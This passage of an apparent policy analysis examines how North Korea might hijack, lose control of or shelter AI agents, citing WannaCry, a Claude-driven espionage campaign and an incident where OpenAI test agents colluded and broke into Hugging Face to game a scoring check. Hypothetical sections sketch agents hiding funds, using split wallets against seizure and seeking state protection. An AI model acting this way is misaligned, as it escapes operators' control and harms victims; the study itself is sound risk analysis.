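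Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. Segal doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. Companies could reduce the problem cheaply by promising not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra puts more of the responsibility on employers, saying they should expect employees to interview during working hours and should control what employees can download and run.

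### Hijacking an agent and running one

The hackers made Binance's AI tool work for them while Binance continued to run it. There is no sign that they copied it. The tool may have been a simpler assistant rather than an autonomous agent, but hackers could *hijack* an agent in the same way, and the result would differ from running their own. The comparison below is inference.

| | North Korea's own agent | A victim's agent |
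|---|---|---|
| Access to the target at the start | None | Whatever the victim has given it |
| Who pays for its computing power | North Korea | The victim |
| Who can switch it off | North Korea, or the provider if it rents the model | The victim |
| Who can read the records of its work | North Korea, and the provider if there is one | The victim, and its provider if there is one |
| Where it is useful | Against any target | Mainly against its owner |

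A hijacked agent is valuable mostly for its permissions. If the hackers had copied Binance's tool and run it in Pyongyang, they would have had the software but no access to Binance's systems. A fairly weak model with access to the right computers could be worth more to a thief than the best model without it.

Hijacking an agent suits a program that is short of chips and skilled people, because the victim has already bought the hardware, connected the agent to its systems and taught it how those systems work. The hackers only need to reach someone who is allowed to use the agent, and TraderTraitor has years of practice at reaching developers.

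The drawback of hijacking an agent is that its owner can still switch it off, so the agent isn't rogue. This protects the owner only if somebody notices the hijacking in time. At Binance, the theft came nine days after the reported use of the AI tool. By then the hackers controlled the engineers' computers and may no longer have needed the tool.

North Korea could also use its own AI agent to exploit a victim's. The agent might break into a company, find the assistant that the staff use and work out what to ask it. Makhana Mornings notes that Binance's report doesn't establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft, so the case isn't evidence that North Korea has such an agent. It does show that North Korean hackers will use a victim's AI when it helps them. As companies give agents more access, the hackers will have more of them to hijack, even if North Korea never builds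 a good one itself.

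## How a state could lose control of its own agents

North Korea has probably lost control of its own software at least once. WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment in bitcoin, spread around the world on May 12, 2017, and an outsider stopped it. WannaCry wasn't an AI agent, so it only partly shows how a state might lose control of one. Two later cases involve AI agents, but a Chinese espionage group ran the agents in the first and the American company OpenAI ran them in the second. There is no public case of a North Korean AI agent escaping its operators.

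### WannaCry

WannaCry was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. It broke into Windows computers using EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. According to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*, a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen EternalBlue and leaked it a month before the attack. Microsoft had already released a fix, so the worm mostly reached organizations that hadn't installed it or were using old versions of Windows.

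The WannaCry worm spread without anyone having to choose its victims, and it hit North Korea's friends as well as its enemies. The security company Recorded Future says infections began in Spain and quickly reached the United Kingdom, Russia, Japan, Taiwan and the United States. The worm also infected computers in China. Britain's National Audit Office reported more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries in its *Investigation* (2017). Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry* put the number of countries at more than 150.

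The worm did some of its worst damage in England's National Health Service, which wasn't a specific target. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and locked devices at 37 of them. The health service identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated a total of over 19,000. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. According to the National Audit Office, no health service organization paid the ransom.

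Marcus Hutchins, who later investigated HexagonalRodent, stopped the outbreak the same day. WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut itself down if the address answered. Hutchins registered the address and found the off switch "largely by accident", according to Time. Registering it didn't unlock computers the worm had already encrypted or remove every copy. Between May 15 and mid-September, health officials found another 92 organizations whose computers were contacting the address, though some may have been doing so as part of their own security work.

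The WannaCry attackers collected about $140,000, or 70 cents per infected computer. Fourteen IT workers together have to earn that total in a month to meet the usual quota. The attackers used only three bitcoin addresses for all their victims, so they couldn't easily tell who had paid.

Some security researchers concluded from these mistakes that WannaCry had spread too early or too far. Jake Williams, founder of Rendition InfoSec, told Threatpost that it was "version 0.0 and never intended to be in the wild", and had probably escaped from a test computer. Recorded Future's researchers thought it might have been a targeted attack that went wrong, according to IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'*. IBM instead argued from the small ransom that WannaCry was never about money.

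The evidence doesn't justify Williams being "100 percent sure". He argues partly that a professional would have built an off switch that only its owner could use. But Hutchins thought the web address was probably there to stop researchers from studying the malware in a test environment. If so, the attackers never meant it as an off switch, and its lack of protection doesn't suggest an unfinished program. IBM's argument is weak too, because a badly designed payment system would also explain the small ransom. The payment system is still good evidence that the attackers weren't ready for 200,000 victims, whether the worm escaped or they released it carelessly.

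The NSA linked WannaCry to the Reconnaissance General Bureau with only "moderate confidence" in June 2017. The American and British governments publicly blamed North Korea that December, according to the references in Pikkat's *WannaCry (2017)*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* later attributed the attack to a North Korean hacking team.

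WannaCry shows that North Korean hackers can release malware they can't call back, and that it can harm the countries that shelter their colleagues. It is much weaker evidence of how an AI agent would behave. The worm had no goal and couldn't adapt, so registering one web address was enough to stop it everywhere. An agent might notice that some of its copies had stopped and try something else. But unlike the worm, an agent could also check whose computer it had reached and leave a Russian ministry alone.

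If Williams is right about how professionals build off switches, a more competent attacker would have made WannaCry harder for outsiders to stop. Hutchins was able to stop it because anyone could use its off switch. If only the Bureau could have used the switch, everyone else would have had to rely on the Bureau to stop the attack.

### The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

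People kept the most important decisions for themselves:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organizations to attack |
| Exploring a network | Listed its systems and looked for weaknesses, at several targets at once | Whether to move on to an attack |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested the attack, then carried it out | Whether to approve the attack |
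| Going deeper | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Whether to use them on especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | What to take and keep |

These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. People accounted for about 3 to 5 percent of the time in both cases, less than the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign.

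The spies don't seem to have lost control of Claude, but they had to check its results because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered the need for these checks an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

False reports can weaken control even when an agent obeys every order. If an officer approves the next step because of a discovery the agent invented, the officer has only nominal control over that decision. AI models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so such errors may now be rarer, but officers may then check for them less often.

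Anthropic could also intervene, because the campaign ran on its service. It closed the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days. If the spies had lost control of their agents, Anthropic could have stopped the agents by closing the same accounts. Hackers who run a private model avoid that interference, but they have no outside provider to shut down their agents if they lose control.

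### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, contrasts this with the Claude campaign, which people directed throughout.

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by starting tens of thousands of agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

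About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly took part, some perhaps only briefly.

Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the exercises. Each exercise required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

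Most of the agents already had the right flag because they had worked out how the exercises generated it. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it, so they broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for clues about how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the break-in didn't help the agents even with their own goal.

Many of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. They joined anyway because they expected the research to help the whole group and because they tended to help their peers. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Some agents refused to take part. Platformer reports that METR's search found only three to six agents that briefly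 considered telling a person.

The attack faded on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13, but agents went on to attack OpenAI's research network until July 19. That day, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the exercises. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, nine days after the attack began. An OpenAI team had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how important it was.

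METR's account is limited mainly to the week of July 7 to 13. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing without explanation.

PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues that "gone rogue" wrongly describes the incident and distracts from the real problem. The phrase is misleading in at least one way, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing. For more than a week it had the power to stop them but didn't know it needed to, and a state could easily end up in the same position.

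### Starting an unauthorized deployment and keeping it going

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied how far agents inside AI companies could get without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to shut down.

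To last, such a group would have to do many things right in a row: keep its access to computers, make backup copies and leave nothing suspicious in the company's billing records and logs. According to *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026), David Rein, a researcher who spent three weeks testing this at Anthropic, expected the company to catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most.

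This finding is old by the field's standards, and METR expected such deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months. It is also about companies that keep detailed records and employ people to read them. An agent working for a North Korean team might run on a rented server that nobody checks as long as the money arrives, so it could last longer than one at Anthropic even if it were less capable.

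### Four routes to losing a revenue agent

Everything in this part is inference, and the agent in it is hypothetical. Suppose a team in the Reconnaissance General Bureau runs an agent that steals cryptocurrency from software developers, much as HexagonalRodent does. The team must bring in $100,000 a month. The team could lose control of the agent in four ways.

The agent could spread beyond its target. Suppose it breaks into a freelance developer's computer, finds passwords for six of the developer's clients and leaves a copy of itself on each client's servers. One client is a shipping company in Shenyang. The team has told the agent to avoid Chinese victims, but the company rents its server in Singapore, so the agent doesn't recognize it as Chinese. To shut everything down, the team now has to find all seven copies and any others they may have made. The mistake could have serious consequences,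 since China tightened its surveillance of North Korean IT workers after one allegedly stole military secrets.

The agent could also pursue its goal too literally. Suppose the team tells it to maximize the balance of the team's wallets by the end of each month. Cashing out through a broker who takes a 5 percent fee would reduce that balance, so the agent might delay and leave the regime with coins it can't spend. Or it might find the keys to another North Korean unit's wallet and empty it, which would raise the team's total without making the country richer. OpenAI's agents made a similar mistake when they broke into Hugging Face to satisfy a check that didn't exist. The team can still correct or switch off an agent like this, but may see no reason to because the balance looks healthy.

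An agent that holds its own wallets and servers is harder to bring back under control. The team would have good reason to give it both, because hosting companies close accounts without warning and stolen coins may have to move between wallets too fast for an officer to approve each transfer. So the team lets the agent keep $50,000 in ether and rent new servers as needed. A year later, police in another country arrest the only officer who had the list of accounts. The agent keeps stealing and paying for servers, and it is now a rogue agent although it has never disobeyed an order. The Bureau can't freeze its wallet because ether has no issuer.

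There is some evidence that agents would struggle to support themselves. In one test that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could. It earned nothing in any of its four attempts. Another AI system, running a shop in San Francisco, made such bad scheduling mistakes that the shop had to close for three days. But these systems were trying to earn money honestly and from scratch. An agent that already had $50,000 could rent a small server for decades without earning anything.

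The team could reduce this risk by keeping most of the money in a wallet that needs an officer's signature and giving the agent only a month's expenses at a time. The agent would then run out of money soon after the officers stopped funding it, but it would also stop working whenever an officer was slow to approve the next payment.

Finally, someone else could take over the agent. It has to read messages from the developers it is trying to rob, and one of them could write a reply that the agent mistakes for an order from its own team. I know of no public case of outsiders taking over a state's agent this way, but the OpenAI agent that accepted "GO" from another agent shows that such a mistake is possible. Someone could also break into the team's server. North Korean groups haven't always protected their systems well, as HexagonalRodent's exposed database and Kimsuky's logs showed. The intruder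 might be a criminal who wants the wallets, or a foreign intelligence service that leaves the agent running to watch the team.

The thief could also be one of the regime's own people. The former intelligence operatives whom North Korea caught robbing its banks in 2026 would have found a working theft agent very useful. States have lost control of hacking tools to outsiders before. The NSA developed EternalBlue and lost it, and within about a month the WannaCry attack used it against hospitals in an allied country.

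### Would a covert state do better or worse than a company?

North Korea would have less help than OpenAI had in finding out what its agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI then brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research. Painter explained METR's findings to a Senate subcommittee in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The same week, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the incident (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Nobody outside North Korea could force the Bureau to explain what its agents had done, and the Bureau could hardly bring in outside investigators such as METR. It could read public reports about its agents' victims, but it might not recognize its own agent in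 them.

Reports of problems would also spread slowly inside the Bureau. At OpenAI, a warning from late May didn't reach the right people in time, even though staff there had much less to fear from reporting a problem. A North Korean officer who admits to losing control of an agent might be punished, and may work for a manager who has a quota to meet. Because so many separate bodies run teams, one team might not learn that another had already faced the same problem.

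Servers abroad would make it harder to act on a warning. OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on its own exercises. The Bureau would have rented servers under false names in countries that want to catch its staff. If it lost the password to one, it couldn't prove to the hosting company that it was the customer. It also couldn't warn the victims without admitting that the agent was North Korean.

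The agents might be more likely to misbehave. OpenAI ran its exercises without many of the safeguards it gives customers. When it later repeated them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A team that wants an agent to steal would probably remove such safeguards, then give it difficult targets and demand results. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face under similar conditions.

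North Korea would also have some advantages. It could keep its deployments small, and may have to if it is short of chips. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long records to go through, but a team running ten agents could read a good part of what those agents did. Each agent would also have fewer others to conspire with. Small numbers offer less protection if the agents can copy themselves, as WannaCry did.

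Tight command should help once senior officials know about a problem. Kim Jong Un could order every agent shut down without consulting customers or shareholders. But OpenAI was also willing to accept large costs. It paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Kim's order would also reach only the officers, and if they no longer had the passwords, the agents would keep running.

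The regime would probably be most willing to shut down an agent that had embarrassed it or angered China. It would find it harder to shut down one that was still bringing in money. A manager who needs $100,000 by the end of the month has a strong reason to describe odd behavior as a minor fault and leave the agent running.

North Korea would probably be slower than a company to notice that it was losing control, but might act faster once its leaders knew. The delay in noticing is likely to matter more. OpenAI took about eight weeks to stop its agents after the first sign of trouble, and most of that time passed before the right people understood the problem. In that time, a revenue agent could copy itself, rent more servers and fill wallets that its team doesn't know about.

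## Whether North Korea would shelter an agent it cannot command

North Korea is not known to have sheltered an autonomous agent. But it has given asylum to people who arrived with goals of their own, and its hackers do business with criminals who don't take orders from them. These precedents give some idea of how the regime might treat a rogue agent, though the regime could also copy an agent, which it couldn't do with a person.

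### The hijackers of 1970

On March 31, 1970, nine members of the Red Army Faction, a Japanese group that wanted a simultaneous world revolution, hijacked a Japan Airlines plane with swords and a homemade bomb. They had hoped to reach Cuba, but the plane couldn't carry enough fuel, so they went to Pyongyang, where North Korea gave them asylum.

The hijackers had planned little beyond that. Takazawa (2018) reports in *How Japanese Student Radicals Became Juche Believers in North Korea* that the full group had met only twice before the hijacking and learned each other's real names after it. They asked the ruling Workers' Party for military training, a way back to Japan within the year, lectures, field trips, Japanese newspapers and a radio. They got the lectures and field trips. Whenever they asked about military training, officials said they would think about it, which one hijacker, Kimihiro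 Abe, eventually understood as a refusal.

The hijackers spent four days in a first-class hotel, then the Party moved them to a guest house in the country. It gave them a chef, an attendant and tailor-made suits. They had brought almost nothing, so they depended on the Party even for toothbrushes. They weren't allowed to go out freely, and nobody told them where the house was. When they shouted revolutionary slogans on their morning runs, an official pointed out that people on nearby farms could hear them, and they stopped.

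The hijackers' teachers taught only *juche*, Kim Il Sung's ideology of self-reliance. When the hijackers gave a wrong answer, the teachers repeated the same lecture, without arguing, until they gave the right one. In 1971 the hijackers began criticizing their old beliefs and one another, and on May 1, 1972, they announced their conversion at a press conference in Pyongyang.

Takazawa calls this brainwashing. The hijackers' memoirs, on which the account relies, describe something closer to a sincere change of mind. Abe recalls crying at films about the Korean resistance to Japan. But the hijackers wrote those memoirs in North Korea, so they may not have felt free to describe it any other way.

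Japanese authorities say the group then worked for the regime. The abductions were partly meant to find recruits for the hijackers' group, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Abductions of Japanese Citizens by North Korea* (2012). Two Japanese men disappeared in Europe in 1980, and a woman, Keiko Arimoto, in 1983. Japan issued an arrest warrant for Abe in 2002 and for two of the hijackers' wives in 2007. Police suspected Abe of helping to abduct Arimoto so that she would marry a Japanese man in North Korea, according to The Japan Times' *Member of JAL hijacking suspected in abduction* (2002).

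The three suspects deny the charges, but Megumi Yao, the former wife of another hijacker, has admitted taking Arimoto to North Korea. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *私が有本恵子さんを北朝鮮に連れて行きました よど号ハイジャック犯の妻の証言* says Yao handed Arimoto over to a North Korean spy and later ran a snack bar in the Japanese port of Yokosuka while spying there.

The evidence about another hijacker, Yoshimi Tanaka, is more mixed. Japanese authorities say he worked for North Korean intelligence, according to The Japan Times' *Red Army fugitive returned for trial* (2000). In March 1996, police arrested him near Cambodia's border with Vietnam on suspicion of passing counterfeit $100 bills in Thailand. The Cambodia Daily reported that he had spent several days holed up in a North Korean diplomatic vehicle. A Thai court acquitted him of the counterfeiting charge in 1999, according to The Japan Times' *Red Army figure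 admits hijacking* (2000). The vehicle is better evidence than the charge because it suggests that North Korean officials were still protecting him 26 years after the hijacking.

In 2014 four of the hijackers were still living in North Korea, at a site locals called the Japanese village, according to The Japan Times' *Revealed N Korea hideout of Red Army Faction fugitives* (2014). Eight wives had joined the group from Japan, and the families had 18 children, all of whom had since gone to Japan. The residents could make international phone calls and send emails. In November 2024 they told supporters in Japan that this contact would end on December 1, apparently because the authorities were cutting it off.

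Applying the Red Army Faction case to AI agents requires inference. The regime took in the nine hijackers, whom it didn't command, and refused for decades to hand them over, so it might also refuse a foreign government's demand to shut down an agent. But sheltering an agent means letting it operate, and the regime never let the hijackers pursue their revolution from Pyongyang. It isolated them and made them dependent, and within about two years they had become its followers.

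An agent wouldn't be grateful for gifts such as a suit. If officials had its model's parameters, the regime could try to retrain it, but the regime would then be taking command of the agent rather than sheltering it. The regime also had a reason to keep the hijackers that might not apply to software. If it wanted Japanese people who could work for it in Europe, it needed the hijackers or others like them, because it couldn't copy people as it might copy an agent.

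### Business with ransomware gangs

According to the MSMT, North Korean hackers have worked with Russian-speaking criminals since the 2010s, and at least two North Korean groups had deepened that cooperation by 2025. The partners are ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. The MSMT describes these gangs as criminal organizations, not arms of the Russian state.

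One of them, Qilin, rents out its encryption program. Customers break into a company, lock its files with the program and share the ransom with the gang. The North Korean group Moonstone Sleet has rented Qilin's program since at least February 2025 and used it against several victims, including an American healthcare provider. Moonstone Sleet already had its own ransomware, FakePenny, which it had used against an American defense contractor in 2024. The MSMT doesn't explain why the group rented Qilin's, but it may have wanted a better program, or one that would make victims suspect Russian criminals first.

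The Play gang, which has attacked more than 900 victims since 2022, is more selective and doesn't offer its program openly. Between May and September 2024, Andariel broke into a victim's network in an intrusion meant to deploy Play's ransomware. The MSMT concludes that Andariel probably cooperated with the gang or was affiliated with it. That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how close they were. Andariel could have been a regular partner or could have sold Play access to a single network.

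North Korean hackers also offered stolen data to members of a third gang, Stormous, in 2024. The data came from NASA, the government of the United Arab Emirates, a Spanish healthcare group, an Austrian jet charter company and a private American company. The MSMT doesn't report that Stormous bought any of it.

These dealings show that North Korean hackers will trade with people they can't command when they get something specific in return. But the dealings aren't examples of shelter, because none of the gangs is known to operate under North Korean protection. More often, the hackers need hosting themselves. Russians set up many of the mixers and exchanges the hackers use, often on servers in the Netherlands or Germany.

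A rogue agent that sold hacking tools online could do business with North Korea. A group like Moonstone Sleet would pay for the tool and might never ask who made it. The sale wouldn't require anyone in North Korea to host the agent or take responsibility for it.

### What the agent would want and what it could offer

The rest of this section is inference, and all the agents in it are hypothetical.

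An agent wouldn't need to be hostile to humans to look for a host. Wiblin points out that developers reward AI models for solving problems very aggressively. Suppose someone tells an agent to make as much money as possible by trading cryptocurrency, then loses the ability to direct it. The agent may work out that ten copies can watch ten times as many markets, and that it will earn nothing if a hosting company deletes it. It would then have reasons to seek more computing power and protection from shutdown, though nobody gave it either goal.

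North Korea would be a poor source of computing power because it is probably short of advanced chips. It could help more with accounts, through the facilitators and brokers who already serve its IT workers and hackers. An agent with $10 million in ether could pay North Korea to set up a company within that network, lease a building and pay the electricity bill in ordinary money.

North Korea could also offer protection from foreign police, but only in places it controls. If the agent ran on a rented server in Germany, a German court could order the hosting company to switch it off even if Pyongyang objected. Nothing would protect the agent from North Korea. The hijackers were safe from Japanese police for decades, but North Korea could cut off their email whenever it liked.

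In return for shelter, the agent could offer money or skill. Skill might be worth more, because North Korea has few people who could have altered Safe{Wallet}'s website without anyone noticing. An agent that could do this reliably might help North Korea steal more from an exchange than the agent could pay it directly.

The agent could also offer deniability, though probably not much. The regime could truthfully say that it hadn't ordered the agent's crimes, but it already denies thefts that its own hackers commit, and investigators who traced an agent to a North Korean front company would probably assume that North Korea commanded it.

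There is little evidence that any rogue agent could make North Korea an attractive offer yet. METR doubted in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies could make themselves very hard to shut down, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face that July still depended on OpenAI's computers. North Korea can also get far more stolen cryptocurrency from its own hacking group, TraderTraitor, than from such an agent.

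### Comparing shelter with copying

Suppose a much more successful agent does appear, and the regime could either shelter or copy it. The figures below are invented to show how the choice works.

If the regime shelters the agent, it receives a share *s* of the agent's yearly income *R*. It also accepts a chance *q* that the agent will seriously harm North Korea's interests, causing a loss *L*. Sheltering the agent is therefore worth *sR* − *qL* on average.

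If the regime copies the agent instead, it keeps all of the copy's income, *R′*, but pays the running cost, *C*. The copy has its own chance of doing serious harm, *q′*, so copying is worth *R′* − *C* − *q′L*.

| | Shelter the original | Run a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $500 million | $300 million |
| Share that reaches the state | 50 percent, or $250 million | All of it, $300 million |
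| Running cost to the state | None | $50 million |
| Chance of serious harm in a year | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Average loss, if serious harm costs $1 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Value to the state | $150 million | $200 million |

The 50 percent share is about what IT workers hand over to the organizations that run their teams. The $1 billion loss is also a plausible size. If the agent robbed a large Chinese bank and China expelled all the North Korean IT workers it hosts in response, the regime would lose the earnings of 1,000 to 1,500 people. At the usual quota of $10,000 a month each, that is $120 million to $180 million a year, so the loss would reach $1 billion in roughly six to eight years. Losing access to Chinese brokers could make the loss much larger.

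Copying wins in this example, but only because the copy is less likely to do serious harm. Without the risk, each choice would be worth $250 million. The result is sensitive to several of the assumptions:

- Sheltering becomes better if the copy earns less than $250 million, perhaps because officers can't get it to work as well as the original.
- It also becomes better if the agent agrees to hand over more than 60 percent of its income.
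- If the copy is as dangerous as the original, the two choices are worth the same.
- If serious harm would cost more than $2.5 billion, sheltering is worse than doing nothing. Copying is worse than doing nothing only above $5 billion.

The agent's size matters even more. An agent that earned $500 million a year would bring in about as much as the MSMT estimates all of North Korea's IT workers earned in 2024. An agent that earned $5 million would pay the state only $2.5 million a year, so it would be worth sheltering only if its chance of causing a $1 billion loss were below 1 in 400 each year. The leadership would therefore have little reason to shelter a small agent, and the first rogue agents to look for a host would probably be small.

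The comparison also leaves out the option of doing both. The regime could shelter the original in return for its $150 million and earn another $200 million by running a copy, as long as the two didn't compete for the same victims. It could also run several copies. If it had the agent's files, it would have to decide whether the original was still worth keeping.

### Why the regime would probably prefer a copy

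North Korea sends security officers abroad to watch even its own workers, so it would be out of character for the leadership to let an agent earn hundreds of millions of dollars, keep half and choose its own targets.

A host can also copy an agent without asking. If the agent runs on a server in Sinuiju, an officer can stop the machine for ten minutes, copy everything stored on it and start it again. To the agent, this might look like a power cut. The officer would then have the agent's code and notes and, if it ran on an open-weight model, the model too. If the agent used a commercial model over the internet, the copy would need a new account with the model's provider, which the provider could close.

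The copy could be useful in ways the original isn't. Officers could order it to avoid Chinese and Russian victims, switch from theft to espionage, or explain its methods to human hackers. They could also stop it when a theft drew too much attention. The original might do some of these things if offered enough in return, but it could also refuse.

An agent that understood this would be wary of moving to North Korea unless it didn't mind being copied. The regime could promise not to copy it, but the agent could not check or enforce the promise. A cautious agent would therefore keep its files elsewhere and buy only the services it needed, much as Qilin and Moonstone Sleet can do business without having to trust each other completely.

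### Why it might shelter one anyway

A copy may be no more obedient than the original, because copying an agent's files also copies whatever made it ignore its last owner. If the original hides money from anyone who might take it, the copy may hide money from the Reconnaissance General Bureau. If the copy in the table were as dangerous as the original and also concealed $60 million of its income, it would be worth only $90 million a year to the state, compared with $150 million from sheltering the original. Retraining might fix the problem, but it takes skills that Kimsuky's hackers, at least, didn't appear to have in August 2026.

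The agent may also have money that a copy couldn't spend. If it stored its wallet key on a North Korean server, an officer could get the key by copying the disk. But it could use a wallet that needs signatures from two of three copies, one each in North Korea, Kazakhstan and Brazil. An officer who seized the North Korean copy would then get one key and no money. If the wallet held $2 billion, the regime might gain more by protecting the agent in return for regular payments than by seizing the server. The split wallet would matter less if the agent had little saved, because a copy could earn new money in wallets that officers controlled from the start.

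North Korea could also lack the chips to run its own copy of the agent, especially if the agent uses thousands of copies of a large model. In that case, it couldn't supply the computing power for the original either. The agent would have to get its chips elsewhere, and North Korea would provide the accounts, front companies and brokers. If North Korea charged 10 percent to turn $100 million of the agent's ether into ordinary money, it would earn $10 million without needing any chips.

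The strongest reason to expect North Korea to shelter such an agent is that a single unit might do it without telling the leadership. Teams already control some of their own money. Andariel, for example, spends ransom money on its own running costs. A manager who didn't want to explain an agent to superiors might not mention it.

A hypothetical manager in Vladivostok has ten IT workers and a combined quota of $100,000 a month. Two workers lose their jobs, and the team falls $20,000 short. An unknown client offers $30,000 a month for the use of a Russian bank account and a small company registered in the city. After a few months, the manager realizes that the client is an AI system that nobody controls. The manager keeps taking the money and reports it as programming income.

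This manager would see the comparison in the table very differently, because the whole country would bear most of the $1 billion loss if the agent robbed a Chinese bank. The manager has to weigh $30,000 a month against the personal risk of being punished, and might also be punished for missing the quota. Security officers look for disloyal people, so they might not notice an AI client, or they might take a share of the payments.

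An agent would also have reasons to prefer this manager to the leadership. A small team is less able to copy the agent, needs its money more and would get into trouble if anyone found out. The arrangement might not last, because the manager could be replaced or another team member could report it. The leadership would then probably copy the agent or shut it down. Protection by one unit is the most plausible kind of shelter in the near future, because the agent would need to earn only thousands of dollars a month to be worth protecting.

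### If the regime doesn't know

North Korea could also host an agent without realizing it. This would require even less from the agent, because North Korean teams often don't meet their clients, but it wouldn't count as sheltering, which has to be deliberate.

For example, an agent could pose as a betting company, order a website from Kyonghung's team in Dandong and ask for a powerful server to calculate odds. The server would run a copy of the agent instead. Kyonghung's programmers would keep it online and fix it when it broke, believing it was a customer's software.

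An agent could also work for the North Koreans by posing as one of the freelancers their IT workers hire. The IT worker would pay it regularly, and might give it access to the employer's systems, thinking the code came from a programmer in Pakistan.

An agent could instead break into a machine that Kimsuky had set up to run language models, which would already have much of the software the agent needs. The hackers might notice that the machine had become slow or was using more electricity than usual, but they might blame the model they had installed and restart it.

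Staff who discovered such an agent might not report it. If Kyonghung's programmers reported one, they would have to admit that a customer had fooled them, and they would lose the fee. If they knowingly left the agent running, they would be sheltering it, even though nobody had planned to.

Foreign investigators who traced stolen coins to an agent on a server that Kyonghung maintained would have trouble telling whether North Korea commanded the agent, sheltered it or had no idea it was there, because the evidence would look much the same in each case. They would need records of who gave the agent its instructions and who could spend its money, and those records might exist only on the agent's own servers.
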